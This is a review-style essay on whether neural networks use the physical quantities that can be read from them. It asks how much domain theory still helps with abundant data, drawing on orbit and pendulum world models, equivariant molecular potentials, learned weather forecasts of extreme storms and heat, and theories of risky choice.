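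An untrained network is a useful control here because it has learned nothing. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) made this comparison with DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict video, using films of a swinging pendulum. Bao constructed quantities from the activations of six untrained copies, and their correlation with the pendulum's energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. Bao used more flexible formulas than a linear probe, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for orbits. But Internò and colleagues compared their probe only with raw positions, not with an untrained transformer, whose random layers might already make force easier to read.

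Bao then looked for evidence that the networks use energy to make predictions. In three copies trained on a pendulum without friction, software searched for a quantity that stayed constant during each film, and each time it found one very close to energy, with correlations of about 0.97. It found nothing comparable in copies trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy. When the copies trained without friction predicted 50 frames ahead from their own output, the quantity drifted. Holding it near its starting value reduced the error by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent, whereas holding a randomly chosen quantity constant usually made the error much larger. In one of the three copies, though, 3 of the 20 random choices reduced the error more than holding the energy-like quantity did. Together, these results give modest evidence that the networks depend on energy.

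A network can also store the right quantities and still update them wrongly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated cart balancing a pole. They added errors to the predictions of a model that represented the cart and pole perfectly. Probes still recovered every quantity perfectly, but the controller that relied on the model did worse and worse. They therefore propose comparing the internal state a network predicts with the state it computes from what actually happened. For orbits, this would test the network's rule for motion as well as its representation of the planet's position.

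The most direct test would be to intervene on the network's activations. In the example at the start of this section, the planet is at (1, 0) and the pull reduces its next *x* coordinate from 1.020 to 0.980. If a researcher found the activations that encode force in Liu and colleagues' short-memory network and doubled the force they represent, the predicted coordinate should fall to 0.940. If it stayed at 0.980, the force could be read from those activations, but the network would not be using it, at least not through them. The same test on the long-memory network would change the size or direction of the ellipse and check whether the planet then followed the new one. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report such a test. Lemos and colleagues had little need for one, because their graph network computes acceleration only through the vectors between bodies.

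In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to make physical quantities readable. Their networks were about the same size as Vafa and colleagues' and also used 7,000 bins, but trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses. While a network learned to predict positions, the researchers also trained extra outputs to predict quantities such as force, energy or angular momentum. They did not use these outputs to make forecasts, so any improvement in the forecasts had to come from changes inside the network.

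Training on angular momentum improved the forecasts. But Christou and colleagues warn that reading a physical quantity from a network more accurately, or estimating acceleration at one moment more accurately, does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. Their results support distinguishing the quantities that can be read from a network from those it uses, and suggest that some readable quantities are more useful than others. The constancy of angular momentum is the modern form of Kepler's equal-area rule, so a network can benefit from angular momentum without representing a force.

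## Does domain theory still help when data and computing power are plentiful?

When data and computing power are plentiful, domain theory often adds little to a network's accuracy on familiar cases. It can still help with cases unlike the training data, and it can make a model easier to understand, though a theory may bring only one of these benefits. How much it helps also depends on the subject. For molecules the theory is an exact symmetry, for weather it is a set of equations that computers can solve only approximately, and for human choice it is a psychological account that nobody thinks is complete.

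### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building knowledge into AI systems is computer scientist Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which starts from the exponentially falling cost of computation. Sutton argues that building in researchers' knowledge of a subject improves results at first, but the improvement levels off, and the added knowledge can make it harder for a system to benefit from more computing power. He argues that such systems are eventually overtaken by search and learning, which do benefit from it.

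His evidence is historical. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

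These examples support a narrower conclusion than Sutton draws. A chess program needs the rules to search through positions, and a Go program needs them to play against itself. The winning programs did not use human advice about good play, but they had a perfect theory of how each move changes the board. Sutton's warning against "building in how we think we think" fits this history. But he also says designers should leave out space, objects and symmetries, which are features of the world as well as of human thought. He acknowledges that successful vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

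Games are also unusual because more computation produces more data. A Go program can play another million games overnight, but more computing power can't extend the record of observed weather.

On the other side, Dobnik and Kelleher point out that theory helps when data are scarce. A theory may also hold where there are no examples at all. Sutton's argument is only about performance, so even if he is right, a scientist might reasonably accept a less accurate model that people can understand.

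### Rotating a molecule

A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way:

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*)

where *g* is a transformation such as a rotation. Suppose a network predicts a force of (1, 0) on an atom, pointing right. If a chemist turns the molecule a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the predicted force should become (0, 1), pointing up. The molecule's energy should stay the same, a special case called invariance. The layers of an equivariant network guarantee all this for every molecule. An ordinary network has to learn it, usually from training examples that its designers have rotated at random, a technique called data augmentation.

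Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, measured how much the guarantee was worth. They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how between three and ten solid objects would move and collide. With little data the equivariant transformer did far better, but augmentation closed the gap when training went through the same examples thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer's loss was still only about half as large for the same amount of computation. The best results followed these curves, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training:

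ordinary loss = 1.03/*C*^0.268

equivariant loss = 0.14/*C*^0.236

By these formulas, an ordinary transformer needs about 12 times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ operations, an amount near the middle of the tested range.

This seems to be good evidence against Sutton because the advantage did not depend on scarce data, although Brehmer and colleagues measured computation by the number of operations rather than by training time. Models with the same operation count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware especially inefficiently, so much of its advantage could disappear in practice. The ordinary transformer also used some domain theory, because they made both networks move each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved the results in early tests.

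Newer work on molecules and materials is more favourable to unconstrained networks. Chemists use networks called interatomic potentials to replace much slower quantum-mechanical calculations of the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) showed that a general-purpose transformer without built-in equivariance can do this, and pointed out that AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, has none either.

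Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained networks with up to 730 million parameters using a design called PET, which does not enforce rotational symmetry. On a test of finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 out of 1, against 0.925 for the best competitor, and it predicted atomic vibrations more accurately than any of the four rivals listed. Across seven collections of molecules, it had the lowest energy errors on all seven and the lowest force errors on five. PET made three times as many passes through the molecular data as its closest rival, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two needed about the same amount overall.

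They also explain why designers can drop some symmetries but not others. They estimate how many altered copies of a structure a network would need in training, assuming that its predictions can change noticeably over a tenth of an ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre).

| Change that should leave the energy the same | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inverting the structure through a point | 2 |
| Rotating an atom's surroundings | About 20,000 |
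| Shifting a repeating structure with a 10-ångström cell | About 1,000,000 |
| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

A network can learn about rotation from a large dataset because the data already contain similar arrangements of atoms at many angles. But no amount of computing power would let it train on all 3 × 10³² orderings of the atoms, so almost every modern network for molecules, including PET, ignores their order by design. Sutton's advice not to build in symmetries therefore seems right for rotation but wrong for the order of the atoms.

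Conservation of energy is also worth keeping, though ordinary accuracy tests can miss its benefit. The force on an atom is the negative slope of the potential energy, *f* = −∂*V*/∂*r*. A network that predicts forces directly, without calculating this slope, runs two to three times faster, but its simulated atoms can gain or lose energy when the total should stay constant. Bigi and colleagues report that such networks often do worse in practical calculations even when their test errors are equal or lower. They recommend direct forces mainly as a faster first stage of training.

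Dropping rotational symmetry can cause trouble too. In one cubic arrangement of titanium atoms, which is unstable at low temperature, symmetry makes all the forces cancel. If a chemist uses an equivariant network to look for a lower-energy arrangement nearby, the search never leaves the starting point. With PET, slight errors kept the forces from cancelling exactly, so the search moved to a different structure. That may be welcome, since the original was unstable, but software that relies on the symmetry being preserved could go wrong. Engineers can still use the theory after training, by averaging PET's predictions over rotated copies of the input to reduce the errors, as Bigi and colleagues did for the materials test.

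With enough data, building rotational symmetry into a network for molecules no longer improves its accuracy on familiar cases. It still guarantees that the outputs change correctly when a molecule is in an unfamiliar orientation, though it often slows the calculations. It does little to make the network easier to understand, because the guarantee doesn't explain how the network computes its outputs.

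### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather is a harder test of theory, because forecasters need to predict events that may never have happened. A physics-based forecast starts from current conditions and solves equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture, one step at a time. A learned forecaster is a network trained on past examples to predict the next state of the atmosphere. The examples usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. Learned forecasters run thousands of times faster than physics-based models and are now often more accurate on average. They still depend on physics indirectly, because ERA5 combines observations with a physical model, and most of them also take their starting conditions from a physical model.

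In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, a learned weather forecaster, could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so they removed from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they trained another version with the same amount of data removed at random but the strong storms kept. They tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

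The control version predicted these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Both versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so a standard test would not have revealed the difference.

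FourCastNet did better when its training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean. Trained without those from the western Pacific, it could still predict that storms there would intensify, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but they didn't help, because different processes drive them. FourCastNet could therefore predict strong tropical storms in a region where its training data had none, but only if the data included similarly strong ones from other regions.

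Adding physics to the training might seem the obvious remedy, but another of Sun and colleagues' results casts doubt on it. In a real cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the pressure difference pushing inwards roughly balances the effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

*g*·∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *V* is the wind speed at distance *r* from the centre, *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *f* depends on latitude. At 20 degrees from the equator, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre requires that surface to rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. Near the centre of a storm, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule whether or not its training included strong storms. The version that predicted strong storms well was no more consistent with physics than the one that failed to predict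 them. A penalty for breaking the rule might therefore make the forecasts more consistent with it without improving them for unprecedented storms.

Newer learned forecasters predict cyclones much better than earlier ones did, but the winds they predict are still too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre, ECMWF. An ensemble is a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. For about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, a learned ensemble called FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based one did. But the strongest winds FGN predicted were too weak for much of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in the strongest winds stayed below 10 per cent.

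Better data may fix that weakness without new equations. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data, which predicted storm strength better than specialised regional models. But neither this study nor Chalumeau and colleagues' comparison withheld strong storms from training, so they don't overturn Sun and colleagues' result.

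### Record heat

Heat records provide far more test cases than cyclones. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026) defined a heat record as a temperature above every ERA5 value for the same place and month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each map square and time separately. Across all of that year's temperatures, two of three leading learned models beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, but on the records HRES beat all three at almost every forecast range. The learned forecasts seemed to be capped, falling further short the more a temperature exceeded the old record.

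Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. All three learned forecasters issue a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39, which is below the record even though there is an even chance of breaking it. HRES simulates one possible future, so it might produce 42.

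Results at longer range fit this explanation. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that learned forecasters had smaller average errors 10 to 15 days ahead because they smoothed their forecasts, while ECMWF's physics-based model predicted more of the heat extremes. Smoothing may not fully explain the difference, though. Zhang and colleagues also raised and lowered all the forecasts in steps and compared hits with false alarms, and HRES still did better.

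Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensemble forecasts for 2022. They included the physics-based ensemble both raw and after a standard statistical correction based on its past errors.

| Ensemble | Improvement in score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
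| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction reduced the number of missed records about as much as switching to a learned ensemble did, so many of the raw ensemble's misses came from errors that simple statistics can fix. The learned ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

The ranking depends partly on which dataset counts as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which both learned models had trained. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble scored better on records at some times of day. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again scored better, though WeatherNext 2's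 advantage three days ahead shrank to 10 per cent.

These results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure on the withheld cyclones. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that an event without precedent in one place may have precedents elsewhere in the training data. For example, a record temperature for London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model has trained on both. Perhaps for this reason, the learned forecaster GraphCast predicted Dubai's extraordinary rainfall of 2024 well. Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and one variable, and they accept that learned models may still have trouble with events that have no precedent anywhere in their training data.

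### A physical core with a learned part

NeuralGCM is a hybrid model designed to combine the strengths of both approaches. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025), a core of physical equations calculates the large-scale motion of the atmosphere, and a network adds the effects of processes too small for the core's grid. The network learned these effects from the differences between the core's output and ERA5.

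*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* reports that its model produced better ensemble forecasts than the leading physics-based models of the time. One version simulated 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours on a single chip. A detailed physics-based model simulated 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores, though on a much finer grid.

NeuralGCM's success shows that a hybrid can be fast and accurate, but it doesn't show that the equations help with unprecedented weather. Sun and colleagues did not test any hybrids on their withheld storms, and warn against assuming that hybrids would do better. The river-flow hybrids are another reason for caution, because their networks could bypass the equations. NeuralGCM also takes sea temperatures as given and has no input for greenhouse gases, so it can't by itself predict how much a rise in emissions would warm the planet.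 *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes NeuralGCM's behaviour under lasting conditions outside its training as largely unexplored.

Long simulations can also become unstable. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) reports that only 22 of NeuralGCM's 37 initial 40-year runs finished stably. Designers can add more theory where they need a guarantee. For example, *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* requires the model to balance water in every column of air.

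Physics-based models no longer give the most accurate forecasts of everyday weather, and learned ensembles probably now predict local heat records better too. Physics-based models still seem safer for storms stronger than any in the training data, but the evidence is mainly that one learned model failed on such storms. Sun and colleagues, who tested it, did not run a physics-based model for comparison. Physical equations also make a forecast easier to understand, because meteorologists know what each term stands for. Their main drawback is the amount of computation they require.

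Domain theory could also inform learned forecasters through their training data. Sun and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, suggest using physics-based models to simulate extreme events that have never occurred and adding the simulations to the training data. This would fit Sutton's preference for general learning methods, but the extra examples would come from domain theory.

### Choosing between gambles

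Psychological theory is much less exact than physics, but it has been surprisingly useful for predicting how people choose between gambles. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, studied thousands of pairs of gambles in what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. They wrote theories of choice as networks with a restricted form, let training find the best version of each, and then relaxed the restrictions step by step. The main steps were:

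| What the network assumes | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Expected utility: people weigh the usefulness of each payoff by its probability | The curve *u* in Σ *p*·*u*(*x*) |
| Prospect theory: people also distort the probabilities | The curves *u* and *π* in Σ *π*(*p*)·*u*(*x*) |
| Each gamble has a value of its own | Any function of a single gamble |
| Nothing about separate values | Any function of both gambles together |

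Here *x* is a payoff and *p* its probability. Suppose someone must choose between an 80 per cent chance of $40 and a certain $30. The gamble is worth more on average, at $32. But if *u* is the square root, the gamble's value is 0.8 × 6.32 = 5.06 and the certain payment's is 5.48, so expected utility predicts that people will take the $30. Prospect theory could also account for this choice by assuming that people treat 80 per cent as a lower probability. The third network can assign any values to gambles, but if it values A above B and B above C, it has to value A above C. The last network doesn't have to follow that rule.

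Each network can do everything the previous one can, so if it predicts new choices better, the assumption it dropped was probably wrong. With enough data, the network that processed both gambles together predicted best, which suggests that the value people put on a gamble depends on the alternative.

Peterson and colleagues then looked for a theory that could predict nearly as accurately as the unconstrained network. Their "mixture of theories" came close. It contains two utility curves and two probability curves, and a network sets the weight of each curve for a given pair of gambles. A psychologist can plot the four curves and see what they imply, although the network that sets the weights is harder to interpret.

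*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, describes BEAST-GB, a model that uses theory as an input instead of a restriction. Its inputs are the prediction of BEAST, the psychological model that Bourgin and colleagues used for pretraining, and other features that behavioural research suggests are important. It then uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. If BEAST overestimates how often people choose gambles with a rare large prize, for example, a tree can lower the predictions for those gambles.

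BEAST can therefore be useful even where it is wrong. Suppose it predicts that 60 per cent of people will take one kind of gamble and 40 per cent another, while the true figures are 80 and 50. A tree can correct both numbers because BEAST gives the two kinds different predictions. An early version of the work, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), points out that when a theory is used with trees, distinguishing problems that lead to different choices matters more than getting the percentages right. On one set of problems, a system with BEAST as its only behavioural feature predicted average choices about as well as an experiment with 17 people would.

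Plonsky and colleagues found that BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on large datasets, and that it also worked well in experimental settings absent from its training. This is the clearest example here of theory helping with both familiar and new cases when data are plentiful. The benefit of Bourgin and colleagues' pretraining, however, disappeared with enough human data. One likely reason is that further training can overwrite the theory in a pretrained network, whereas BEAST-GB receives BEAST's prediction for every new problem.

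Sutton might reply that the networks were still too small or had too little data. Centaur, a fine-tuned language model, has already outperformed many specialised psychological models, so a general method may eventually outperform BEAST-GB on gambles too.

BEAST-GB gained accuracy but lost some intelligibility, because a long series of trees correcting one another is much harder to follow than BEAST alone. Peterson and colleagues instead gave up a little accuracy to get curves that people can read. But BEAST-GB can still help psychologists improve their theory. If its trees keep correcting BEAST in the same direction for one kind of gamble, those gambles are a good place to look for something BEAST leaves out.
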